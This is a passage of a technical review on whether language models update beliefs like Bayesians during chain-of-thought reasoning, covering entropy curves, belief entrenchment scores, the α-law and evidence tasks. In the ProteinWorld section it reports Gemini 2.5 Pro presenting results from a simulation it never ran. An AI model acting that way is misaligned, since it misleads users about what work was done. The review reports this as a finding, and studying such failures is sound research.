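In the following example, growing certainty means growing accuracy. The model will answer correctly with probability 0.7, and the next step moves this to 0.95 with probability 0.444 or to 0.5 with probability 0.556, so the average is still 0.7. Only the move to 0.95 reduces the entropy, from 0.88 bits to 0.29, and its gain is log₂(0.95/0.7) = 0.44 bits. The move to 0.5 raises the entropy to 1 bit and has a gain of −0.49 bits. The average gain over both moves is −0.07 bits, as the inequality requires, but the gain is positive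 when the entropy falls.

If we exchange the two answers, the correct one starts at 0.3 and moves to 0.05 or 0.5. The entropies are the same as before, but the only step that reduces entropy, the move to 0.05, now has a gain of −2.58 bits. In these examples, the assumption holds only when the model already favours the right answer. It may therefore depend largely on whether the questions are within the model's ability.

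### The experiment with sixteen models

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues studied sixteen open models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters. The models are small by current standards, and all date from early 2025 or before. The questions came from four benchmarks: GSM8K and SVAMP (school arithmetic), ARC (multiple-choice science) and the algebra part of MATH (competition problems).

The model wrote one chain per question. At regular points along it, the researchers generated 16 rollouts with the same sampling settings and computed the entropy of the answers. They also computed the surprisal of the correct answer, −log *p*ₖ, which falls as that answer becomes more likely. They correlated entropy with surprisal along each chain and averaged the correlations. A positive average means that the correct answer tended to become more likely as entropy fell.

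| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, base | −0.315 | 0.335 | −0.028 | −0.393 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.755 | 0.766 | 0.712 | 0.487 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | −0.297 | 0.302 | −0.097 | −0.617 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.641 | 0.466 | 0.793 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.783 | 0.663 | 0.698 | 0.288 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.867 | 0.933 | 0.849 | 0.726 |
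| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 7B | 0.795 | 0.593 | 0.783 | −0.775 |

A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned one has also trained on examples of instructions and good replies. The study has six such pairs, and tuning raised the correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was a small drop for LLaMA-3.2-3B on SVAMP. Larger models tended to have higher correlations than smaller ones in the same family.

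According to the paper, a model trained on text learns which answers tend to follow which reasoning. Those answers may be wrong in ordinary text but are mostly right in worked solutions chosen for training. The paper proves only the first part of this, that if reasoning in the training data is informative about the answer that follows, a model that imitates the data closely enough produces reasoning that is informative about its own answer. It doesn't derive the assumption from any training method.

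The Qwen base models fit this account badly. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.783 on GSM8K without instruction tuning, higher than most of the tuned models. Its original training data may have contained many correct solutions.

To test the effect of training more directly, the researchers trained the base version of Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K solutions. The correlation began below zero, rose during training, and stayed positive. Training caused this change, but it presumably also made the model more accurate on GSM8K, so the experiment doesn't show that the link between entropy and correctness improved separately from accuracy.

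Another check ruled out text length as the explanation. When the researchers shuffled the tokens in each partial chain, the correlations for four models, which had ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, fell to between −0.13 and 0.02.

### Why a positive correlation isn't enough

The experiment does not test the assumption directly, as Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues acknowledge. A direct test would require estimating the average gain at every step where the entropy falls, which they considered too much computation. The correlation they measure can be positive even when the assumption is false.

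Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.7, and the next step moves this to 0.95 with probability 0.722 or to 0.05 with probability 0.278. The entropy always falls, so the assumption must fail, and the expected gain is −0.74 bits. But if we measure once before the step and once after, the correlation is +1 in 72.2% of chains and −1 in the rest. The average is 0.44, close to some of the figures for tuned models. In this example, the correlation only shows that the model settles on the right answer more often than on the wrong one.

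The number of rollouts also limits the estimates. A correct answer with a true probability of 5% has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of 16 rollouts. If it doesn't appear, its estimated surprisal is infinite, so the calculation needs a finite substitute.

The most surprising result in the table is the −0.775 for the distilled DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to imitate the long chains of a larger one. The paper attributes the weak results on MATH to problems beyond the models' ability. Another possible cause here is the 600-token limit on each generation, since models of this kind often write thousands of tokens on such problems. The researchers counted unfinished answers as a separate category. If nearly all the early rollouts reach the limit, they fall into that one category and the entropy is close to zero. Later rollouts have less left to generate, so some of them finish. This raises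 both the entropy and the probability of the right answer, which makes the correlation negative even though the chain is making progress.

### Entropy as a warning of errors

Entropy can still help predict errors, even without a general rule linking it to correctness. Zhao sampled five completions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after each reasoning step and classed a chain as "monotone" if its entropy never rose by more than a small tolerance. On the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, monotone chains were right 93.2% of the time and the others 81.7%. On 500 MATH problems, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%, but only 27% of the chains were monotone.

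The fall in entropy from start to finish didn't predict correctness. In a pilot with 300 GSM8K questions, its correlation with a right answer was −0.06, indistinguishable from zero. The average fall was slightly larger for wrong chains than for right ones (0.68 against 0.59, in natural-log units).

By the end of a chain, the model has usually settled on an answer and the entropy is near zero, so the total fall is roughly the entropy at the start. A large fall mostly means that the model was unsure at the start. A chain also counts as monotone if its entropy is near zero throughout, which is likely on an easy question, so part of the monotone chains' advantage may come from easier questions. But the advantage remained when Zhao controlled for rough measures of difficulty, including the agreement among three separate chains.

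In the pilot, 69 of the 221 monotone chains were wrong. Monotonicity can help decide which answers to check, but it doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. When Zhao compared the methods on the same number of answered questions, voting among three or five chains did slightly better than monotonicity.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* also predicts errors from the shape of the uncertainty curve, including its slope and how straight it is. Across five models, the method's score for ranking correct chains above incorrect ones reached 0.807, where 0.5 is chance. But such a signal may not carry over between settings. Song and colleagues note that the meaning of entropy changes with the model, the dataset, the length of the chain and the prompt.

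Another signal of accuracy is whether the model reaches the same answer when it redoes part of its reasoning. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a finished chain partway through, has the model continue from there, and finds that the new answer matches the original more often when the original was correct. The martingale property doesn't guarantee this, since a model with a firm misconception would return to the same wrong answer every time.

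### A sudden change in forced answers

In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) used forced answers instead of rollouts. They made the model answer immediately after each step and measured its uncertainty about the words of that answer. In three reasoning models, they found a long uncertain phase followed by an abrupt change to a confident one. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the accuracy of the forced answers was below 20% in the first phase and above 60% in the second. The change came about 30% of the way through the chain on easy problems and more than halfway through on hard ones.

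They aligned the chains at each chain's sharpest fall in entropy before averaging them, which guarantees a fall at that point in the average curve. The abrupt changes they also show in individual chains are better evidence.

A jump in forced-answer accuracy is consistent with the martingale property. Suppose a model eventually solves 60% of a set of problems. Rollouts let the model finish its reasoning, so their accuracy, averaged over all its chains, is 60% from the first token to the last. Forced-answer accuracy can still start below 20%, because the model has to answer before doing the calculations it needs, and then rise as the model does them.

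Xu and colleagues detect the change with a rule that accumulates likelihood ratios. For each entropy reading *H*, they compare its probability in the confident phase, *f*₁, with its probability in the uncertain phase, *f*₀, and update a running score:

S ← max(0, S + log [ f₁(H) / f₀(H) ])

When the score passes a threshold, the program stops the chain and takes the current answer. Each step counts as evidence about which phase the model is in, but a model can be in the confident phase with a wrong answer. In tests, the method averaged 63.1% accuracy with 11.1% fewer tokens than full chains, while two earlier stopping methods averaged 59.8% and 58.7% accuracy.

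These studies all measure uncertainty about the answer, but other papers measure the entropy of the next token. That entropy can be high before a connecting word such as "Wait" or "So", even when the model gives one number a high probability of following it. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) separates uncertainty about connecting words and formatting from uncertainty about content. In models trained heavily on mathematics or on another model's chains of thought, connecting words and formatting accounted for 26% to 41% of the positions with the highest entropy.

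### Which answer is gaining

Answer entropy, even when measured perfectly, doesn't show which answer the model favours. In the triangle example, going straight to the sum changes the share of 30 cm from 0.6 to 0.4. The entropy is 0.97 bits before and after, but the favoured answer changes from 30 cm to 32 cm.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) records the whole distribution of rollout answers at each point in the reasoning. The paper proves that these distributions determine the entropy curve but can't be recovered from it. For example, if there are only two possible answers, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.9 throughout has the same entropy curve as a model that gives it 0.1 throughout.

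They then sort chains by when the correct answer leads, meaning that no other answer is more common among the rollouts:

| Route | When the correct answer leads | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable success | Throughout | Right |
| Detour success | At the start and the end, with a gap between | Right |
| Rescue | At the end but not at the start | Right |
| Fragile success | Not at the end | Right |
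| Never discovered | Never | Wrong |
| Escape | At the start but not at the end | Wrong |
| Failed rescue | Only somewhere in the middle | Wrong |
| Stochastic miss | At the end | Wrong |

Fragile successes and stochastic misses are possible because the model samples its final answer, and a sample can differ from the favourite.

The study used the same sixteen models and four benchmarks as the group's earlier paper. Models with similar accuracy often had very different mixtures of these routes, and chains from different models could have nearly the same entropy curve but different leading answers. Chains varied more within one model and benchmark than between models. For example, the point after which one answer kept a share of at least 80% had a standard deviation of 0.32 of the chain's length within a model and benchmark, but 0.16 between models.

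Some of the changes in the leading answer are probably noise. If two answers have true probabilities of 55% and 45%, the less likely one leads in about a quarter of sets of 16 rollouts.

The martingale property makes some escapes and failed rescues unavoidable, although Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues suggest that these routes can reveal overthinking, in which a model reasons its way out of a correct answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, the probabilities change in small amounts, and every chain ends in certainty. If the right answer starts with a probability of 0.1, that probability must reach 0.5 in 20% of chains, because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Half of those chains then end correctly, so 10% of all chains are rescues and 10% are failed rescues. In the other 80%, the right answer's probability never reaches 0.5.

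If the right answer starts with a probability of 0.7, the same reasoning gives 40% stable successes, 30% detours and 30% escapes. These escapes can occur without overthinking, since a model that answers correctly 70% of the time must lose the right answer in the other 30% of cases. Larger jumps change the proportions. For example, if the probability goes straight from 0.1 to 1 or 0, there are no failed rescues. The proportions therefore depend on where the model starts and how abruptly it settles on an answer, as well as on any tendency to overthink.

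Stopping early can still help if the program takes the most common answer among the rollouts. If the right answer has a probability of 0.7 at that point, the most common answer is correct, while a single continuation has a 30% chance of being wrong. But this benefit comes from voting, and on a question where the right answer has a probability of 0.3, the same vote would usually pick a wrong answer.

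The most accurate quarter of the model–benchmark pairs averaged 78.8% accuracy and 240 tokens per chain. In these pairs, the favoured answer changed less often than average and settled earlier. In the quarter with the shortest chains, which averaged 56 tokens, the favoured answer changed more often and settled later. The paper presents this second pattern as favouring efficiency, but the accuracy of these pairs was only 18.6%, so many of the chains were probably short because the model wasn't solving the problem.

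## Whether beliefs move predictably during reasoning

Rollouts satisfy the martingale property automatically, but the confidence a model expresses in its text does not have to. He and colleagues looked for violations as a sign of bias in chains of thought, including chains about questions that have no answer key. They call this bias "belief entrenchment", a systematic tendency to update in favour of the view one already holds, whatever the evidence. It is rarely visible in a single chain, because a forecaster who starts at 70% and ends at 85% may have thought of good reasons along the way, so detecting it requires looking for a pattern over many questions.

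### The slope and what it means

Let *b* be the belief that the answer is "yes", and Δ*b* the change in that belief as the reasoning continues. The Martingale Score is the slope β₁ of the straight line that best fits

Δb = β₀ + β₁ b + error

For an ideal Bayesian, the average change is zero at every value of *b*, so the line is flat. In symbols, the slope is Cov(Δb, b) / Var(b), and

Cov(Δb, b) = E[b Δb] − E[b] E[Δb]

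Both terms on the right are zero because the second contains the average change, and the first averages the change at each value of *b* before multiplying by *b*.

Here are invented data for two reasoners who start with the same beliefs about six questions:

| Question | Starting belief | Change, Ann | Change, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
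| 4 | 0.5 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| 6 | 0.8 | −0.10 | −0.07 |

Ann's changes average zero at each starting belief, so her slope is 0. Ben's changes average −0.03 when he starts at 0.2 and +0.03 when he starts at 0.8, so his slope is 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.1. Ben sometimes moves against his first view, as on questions 1 and 6, but not as far as Ann does.

The slope can miss violations, since a reasoner who added 0.1 to every belief would have a slope of zero. A positive slope also means entrenchment only if the line crosses zero near 0.5. If Δb = 0.1*b, every belief rises, including those that started at 0.2, so the reasoner is drifting towards "yes" rather than towards its first view.

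*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* proposes a related test from economics. On average, the movement in a Bayesian's beliefs should equal the fall in their uncertainty, where movement is the squared change in the belief *b* and uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*). Over the six questions, Ann's movement and her fall in uncertainty both total 0.22. Ben's movement totals 0.224, but his uncertainty falls by 0.296, so he becomes more certain than his changes of mind justify.

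### The experiment with six models

He and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the Scout and Maverick versions of Meta's Llama 4. All six date from 2024 or the first months of 2025. The questions came from three domains:

- Forecasting questions from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, about events after the models' training data ended.
- Contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state a view and invite others to argue against it.
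- Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The model played the area chair and had to accept or reject each paper on the basis of its abstract, the reviews and the authors' replies.

The models either wrote a chain of thought or debated with a copy of themselves. They had no system prompt, a prompt to consider that they might be wrong, or a "prior-conforming" prompt to argue only for their existing belief. There were 54 setups with a chain of thought and 54 with debate, each with more than 100 questions. GPT-4o, as the judge, assigned a probability after each step.

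The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought setups, and statistically significant in 48 of those. He et al. give average scores of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review. They seem to have left out the minus signs on the three negative scores when calculating the paper review average. With the signs included, it is 0.057.

These scores are per reasoning step, so their effects can accumulate. Suppose the same slope holds at each of ten steps and the line crosses zero at 0.5. A belief that starts at 0.6 would then end, on average, at 0.64 if the slope is 0.037 and at 0.77 if it is 0.103.

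Averaging the published scores over the six models gives this picture:

| Domain | Chain, no prompt | Chain, critical prompt | Chain, prior-conforming prompt | Debate, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 | −0.010 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 | 0.143 |

In forecasting, the prompts affected the score as expected if it measures entrenchment. In paper review, the instruction to stick to one's first belief removed the average slope, and all three negative scores came from paper review with this instruction. Perhaps the models' beliefs were so extreme after the first step that later steps could only move them back towards the middle. If so, a model that was entrenched from the start can also get a low score.

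The researchers conclude from a pooled regression that debate reduces entrenchment. The averages support this in the first two domains but not in paper review. Debate is also hard to compare with chain-of-thought because one debate turn may contain much more argument than one reasoning step. In the same regression, DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained specifically to reason at length, was less prone to entrenchment than the others.

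### Errors in the measured belief

Random errors by the judge can't explain a positive slope. If the judge scores a starting belief too high, the next score will probably be lower, which looks like a move back towards the middle. Suppose a judge's readings of Ann's beliefs had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Her expected slope would be −0.01 / 0.07, or about −0.14, although her true slope is zero. If the judge makes the same error throughout a chain, the error cancels out of the change and only moves the slope closer to zero.

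Random error in such readings can be large. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, two models wrote several passages of reasoning about the same case and then stated a probability several times after each passage. Only about half of the variation within a case came from differences between passages, and the rest came from repeating the question after the same passage. If a judge's readings are similarly noisy, the true slopes may be steeper than the reported ones.

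A different kind of error would raise the slope. Under the prompt in the paper's appendix, the judge receives all the steps at once and must give a score after each, based only on the text up to that point. Seeing the conclusion may influence the judge's earlier scores. If each of Ann's starting scores were a tenth of the way towards her final belief, her measured slope would be 0.055, above the average for forecasting.

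The judge is also prompted for its own belief as an independent observer of the reasoning, so a score can rise because the judge finds an argument convincing, even if the model's confidence has not changed.

He and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4o, by comparing its scores with those of other raters. Scores from three other language models correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and scores from two people correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 on small samples. So the scores are not specific to GPT-4o. But these correlations compare levels of belief, while the Martingale Score depends on small changes from step to step, and raters could disagree more about those. The human raters did the task the same way as the models, so later steps may have influenced them too.

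### Three explanations for the same numbers

Even with a perfect judge, a positive slope has several possible causes. Suppose a model's text expresses a belief of 0.23 on some questions and 0.77 on others. After the next step, it expresses 0.2 and 0.8. The slope is 0.03 / 0.27 = 0.11, about the average for r/ChangeMyView. This could have happened in three ways:

- The model reasoned in a biased way and gave too much weight to arguments for the side it already favoured.
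- The first statement was too hedged. The question justified 0.2 or 0.8 from the start, and the next step corrected the wording.
- The text became more assertive while the model's underlying belief stayed the same. People often write a tentative opening and a firm conclusion, and a model trained on their text may do so as well.

People hedge this way too. *Cognitive uncertainty* reports that when people are unsure how to work out a problem, their answers shift towards a middle option. On the third explanation, the forecasting study described earlier found that a model's stated confidence was nearly the same with and without a chain, even though the chain changed many of its answers.

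The questions' outcomes could distinguish the second explanation from the other two. If 80% of the events the model first put at 0.77 happen, its first statement was too hedged. If 77% happen, the first statement was right and the later one is overconfident. Telling 77% from 80% would take about 800 such questions for a single step, but fewer for a whole chain, where the gap is wider. The outcomes would not show whether the overconfidence was in the reasoning or only in the wording.

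He and colleagues use outcomes differently, by comparing the size of each setup's Martingale Score with its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0). A lower Brier score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In forecasting with a chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, while a score of 0.04 corresponded to one above 0.25. The link between entrenchment and worse predictions remained when they controlled for the domain, the model, the prompt and the use of debate.

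This is evidence against hedging as the main cause. A model that only corrected a cautious first statement should end up with a good forecast, so setups with more correction shouldn't have worse Brier scores. But assertive wording would produce the same link that biased reasoning would. For an event with a 60% chance, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.24. If firmer wording leads the judge to read the forecast as 0.8, the expected score rises to 0.28.

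The paper describes the effect on accuracy as causal. But the setups differ in many ways, and a prompt that tells a model to ignore the other side could make its forecasts worse and raise its slope without one causing the other. Even with the positive slopes, beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth on average during reasoning.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. They did not find the link with accuracy in paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as ground truth. They did not systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, a group that now includes most leading models. They also tested only the model's own reasoning, without outside evidence.

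### A possible mechanism

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) suggests how entrenchment could arise. In the paper's account, a language model first samples a hypothesis and then generates every step with that hypothesis in the context. Text that contradicts the hypothesis becomes unlikely, so the chain mostly supports it. The model's final confidence is then based on this one-sided chain.

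Commitment of this kind produces a positive slope only if the model picks the favoured side more often than its belief warrants. If a model believes "yes" with probability 0.6, and commits fully to "yes" 60% of the time and to "no" otherwise, its average final belief is still 0.6.

Low-temperature sampling can have this effect. He and colleagues ran most of the models at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60–40 choice between two tokens into roughly 98–2. However, a positive slope does not require a low temperature. They ran Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.0, which leaves the choice at 60–40, and its average slope across the chain-of-thought setups was 0.081, compared with 0.062 for the other five models.

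### Tests on generated data

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes apply the martingale property to data instead of reasoning. They imagine a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A language model predicts the result for a later patient, either directly or after making up results for the patients in between. The made-up results add no information, so the direct prediction should match the average of the predictions made after many different sets of made-up results.

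They tested this with simulated data. In one experiment, a model saw 50 flips of a biased coin and then generated 25 or 100 more. The researchers checked whether the average result stayed the same throughout the generated sequence, and whether the relation between earlier and later results depended on how far apart they were. They compared both measurements with the range expected from a true Bayesian model.

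With 25 new results, most models passed, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 new results. Most models also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed with short text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues expected even a good approximation to fail sometimes in long sequences, because a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. They therefore based their main tests on short sequences.

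*LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) accepts that transformers violate the martingale property but argues that they still perform optimally by information-theoretic measures. The finding of a violation does not carry over directly to a chain of thought, because the test is for data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin tosses or patients in a trial. The steps of a chain build on one another, so their order matters, and a reasoner need not predict the same content for step 3 as for step 10. Falck and colleagues leave chain of thought to future work.

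### Tests on repeated answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked a model to answer the same question up to 100 times in a row, one letter per line, with all its earlier answers in the context. Before each answer, they recorded the exact probability the model gave to each option. If these probabilities form a martingale, each option's average probability over many runs should be the same at every line.

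In Llama-3.1-8B, the average drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient. For example, the probability of option A might predictably rise after one sequence of answers and fall after another, and the two changes would cancel in the average.

The stable belief was often worse than the model's ordinary answer. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama was right 78.0% of the time when asked once, but only 50.0% with repeated answers. When the prompt included five answers the model had given separately, accuracy returned to 78.0% and the drift mostly disappeared. The researchers also trained models to make their early probabilities match their later ones. This reduced the drift further, and it improved some measures of calibration but worsened others.

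The early drift may partly be a failure to follow an unusual instruction, because the prompt instructs the model to draw each answer independently of the earlier ones. A model that did so would give the same probabilities on every line and pass the test, however poor those probabilities were.

The main experiments contain no reasoning between the answers. An appendix reports preliminary results for sequences of complete solutions, each with its own reasoning and answer. These results compare one solution with the next, so they don't show how a belief changes between steps within a solution.

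### Testing a single chain

The martingale property concerns the average over possible outcomes, and a single chain shows only one of them. If a belief rises from 0.6 to 0.9, it may have been equally likely to fall to 0.3. He and colleagues address this by averaging over many questions, so their score describes a model's behaviour across the whole set.

Whether beliefs move predictably also depends on how researchers measure them. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, compare two probabilities at the same point in a chain. The first is the probability that the model's final answer will be right, which can't drift predictably because it already averages over all the ways the model might continue. The second is the probability that the model would be right if it had to answer at that point, and this one can drift predictably. They prove that the gap between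 the two equals the expected change in the second by the end of the chain.

They found large, predictable changes in forced answers on competition mathematics. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the accuracy of forced answers in chains that were still running rose by a total of 8.5 percentage points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20.0 points in a 7-billion-parameter model. This improvement would be expected if the models were still calculating, and is not a sign of bias.

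Sometimes the predictable change was downward. The researchers chose 379 points where the smaller model's forced answer was already right, so accuracy could only stay the same or fall. Continuing the reasoning lowered it by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of these points, all four new continuations kept the right answer.

They also inserted a false correction at 90 such points. Forced answers were then right only 32.2% of the time, but 93.6% of the continued chains still reached the correct answer. If forced answers are taken as the model's beliefs, those beliefs became much less accurate and then predictably recovered.

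Averages by position in the chain can also mislead, because short chains drop out. In the smaller model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points, even though their answers improved over the same range. The chains that finished early were mostly correct, and losing them lowered the average by 16.8 points. Average belief at each step number could rise or fall for the same reason.

A more direct test would ask the model, partway through a chain of thought, for its probability that a particular answer is correct. Researchers would then sample many possible next steps from that point, ask again after each, and compare the average of these probabilities with the original one. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* comes close to this design. It measures how much probabilities differ after different passages of reasoning, but does not compare their average with a probability from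 before the reasoning.

Stated probabilities that fail such a test are inconsistent, but they may still be sincere. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) checks stated probabilities against the law of iterated expectations, which implies the martingale property. It notes that a decision-maker can sincerely hold beliefs that are not fully consistent.

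## Updating on evidence given by an experimenter

A prompt can include evidence from outside the model, such as a measurement or the result of a check. Unlike the steps a model writes from the question alone, this evidence can carry new information about the correct answer. If the experimenter knows how probable the evidence is under each answer, Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior, which the experimenter can compare with the model's stated probabilities.

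### The α-law

Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *The α-Law of Observable Belief Revision in Large Language Model Inference*, summarise a model's updating with a single number, α:

log q₁(i) = α [ log q₀(i) + log b(i) ] + c

Here *q*₀(*i*) is the probability the model states for answer *i* before it sees the evidence, and *q*₁(*i*) is the probability it states afterwards. *b*(*i*) is the strength of the evidence for answer *i*, and the constant *c* makes the new probabilities add to one.

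If α is 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model gives the first a probability of 60%, and the evidence favours it by 0.9 to 0.1. The correct odds are 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, or a probability of 93%. The model raises these odds to the power α, so an α above 1 makes it too confident and an α below 1 makes it too cautious. An α of 1.163 would give 95%, and 0.54 would give 80%. Because α applies to the prior as well as the evidence, any value other than 1 also changes the belief when the evidence favours neither answer. With an α of 0.5, a belief of 60% would drop to 55%.

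Farmer and colleagues also prove that, under repeated updates on the same *b*, the belief settles at a fixed point if α is below 1 and generally moves towards certainty if α is 1 or more. They call the second case unstable. But the belief should move towards certainty if each update brings a new, independent report. If each update repeats the first report, the belief should stop changing after the first update.

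In the main experiment, a model wrote eight candidate solutions to a problem and stated a probability for each answer. The researchers then showed it the results of an automatic check and asked for the probabilities again. They tested two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, both since replaced by newer ones, on four sets of science, mathematics and general reasoning questions. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, α ranged from 1.032 to 1.312, with a mean of 1.163 and a standard deviation of 0.084. Farmer and colleagues describe this as near-Bayesian updating with slight overconfidence.

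### The choice of 0.9

This description depends on a number that the researchers chose. They built *b* from the answer key, giving the right answer a weight of 0.9 and dividing the remaining 0.1 among the wrong ones. When they recalculated α with other weights, using the same replies from the models, they got very different results:

| Weight on the right answer | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
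|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1.455 | 1.397 | 1.307 | 1.190 | 1.028 | 0.700 |

The same behaviour therefore counts as overconfident or overcautious depending on how reliable the check is assumed to be. The table's figure for the weight of 0.9 is 1.028, which comes from fitting one line to all the records. The higher figure, 1.163, is the plain average of the eight combinations.

The check compared answers with the known solution, so a model could reasonably treat it as more than 90% reliable. Suppose a model gives four options equal probability, then raises the one the check supports to 99%, and the check is 99% reliable. This update is perfect, but its α would be 1.73 if calculated with a weight of 0.9.

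The evidence also always pointed to the right answer, and more than 99% of the answers analysed were right, so the experiment provides little information about how models handle misleading evidence. After the models had replied to correct evidence, Farmer and colleagues changed the calculation by moving the 0.9 to a wrong answer in some cases. This lowered α, and they concluded that models follow whatever evidence they receive, although no model was given a false result.

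In a second experiment, GPT-4 revised its probabilities seven times on each of 198 science questions, with feedback from a simulated checker. The average α fell from 0.84 at the first revision to 0.74 at the sixth, then to 0.54 at the seventh. The researchers take this as a sign that repeated revision stabilises itself. GPT-4's probabilities may instead have mostly settled by then. If a model has reached 90% and correctly ignores a repeat of the same report, the formula gives an α of exactly 0.5, because it treats the repeat as new evidence that should have changed the model's probability.

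Farmer and colleagues suggest that each step of a chain of thought could also count as evidence *b*, but they leave measuring this to future work. Measuring it would be hard because there is no reference value for how strongly a sentence the model has just written supports each answer.

### Measurements with known probabilities

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, avoid having to choose a weight by putting all the probabilities in the prompt. In their ProteinWorld task, a model has to identify an invented protein from laboratory measurements. The prompt gives the prior and the distribution of each measurement for each protein, so the correct posterior can be calculated from it.

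In one simple case, four proteins were equally likely before the measurement, which was −1.466. This value has a probability density of 0.354 for the protein Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and almost zero for the other two. The correct probability of Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 96.7%. With its reasoning mode off, Google's Gemma-4-31B gave Xylocorein 64.3% and Nebulase 35.7%. It correctly ranked Xylocorein first, but at odds of 1.8 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. With reasoning on, the model worked out each density in writing, applied Bayes' rule and gave exactly the right posterior.

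The same pattern held in the full simple version, which had eight proteins and up to six measurements. Without reasoning, all five models tested moved far from the correct posterior after a few measurements. This also led them to choose worse experiments, and they ended up giving the true protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did. The three models that had a reasoning mode stayed close to the correct posterior throughout when they used it. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or chains of thought that reached the length limit.

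In a harder version, the measurements depend on hidden quantities that affect one another, and no simple formula gives the likelihoods. A computer can estimate them by simulating many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without a tool for running code it reported the results of a simulation that it had never run. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it approximated too crudely and ruled out two proteins that were still possible. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a correct simulation. These are its answers in one case:

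| Protein | Accurate estimate | Reasoning and Python | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

Gemma-4-31B didn't invent a simulation in this situation, so the fault isn't common to all reasoning models.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters infer a hidden quantity from evidence given over several turns of a conversation. Larger models inferred it better, and their updates occasionally matched the Bayesian posterior, but they did not reliably use their inferences to forecast outcomes.

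### Choosing evidence and using it

In ProteinWorld, a wrong belief can lead to a badly chosen experiment, which then affects later beliefs. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, designed a game that scores choosing experiments separately from forming beliefs based on the results. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and green 10%, while the others show each colour half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one.

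A red result multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the biased one, relative to any other button, by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Three reds and one green multiply the odds by 1.8³ × 0.2 ≈ 1.17, so a single green nearly cancels three reds.

The researchers compared each player with a Bayesian who saw the same results and made the best possible final choice. The difference in success rate measured how well the player used the evidence. They then compared that Bayesian with a near-optimal program that also chose its own presses, to measure how well the player had chosen what to observe.

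The 46 people who completed the game were right about 61% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. More reasoning mainly helped models use the evidence, and the best models matched or beat people at this. More reasoning improved the models' choice of buttons only modestly, and skilled people were still clearly better at choosing. Models with little or no reasoning were about as accurate after 15 presses as after two, so they were hardly using the extra evidence.

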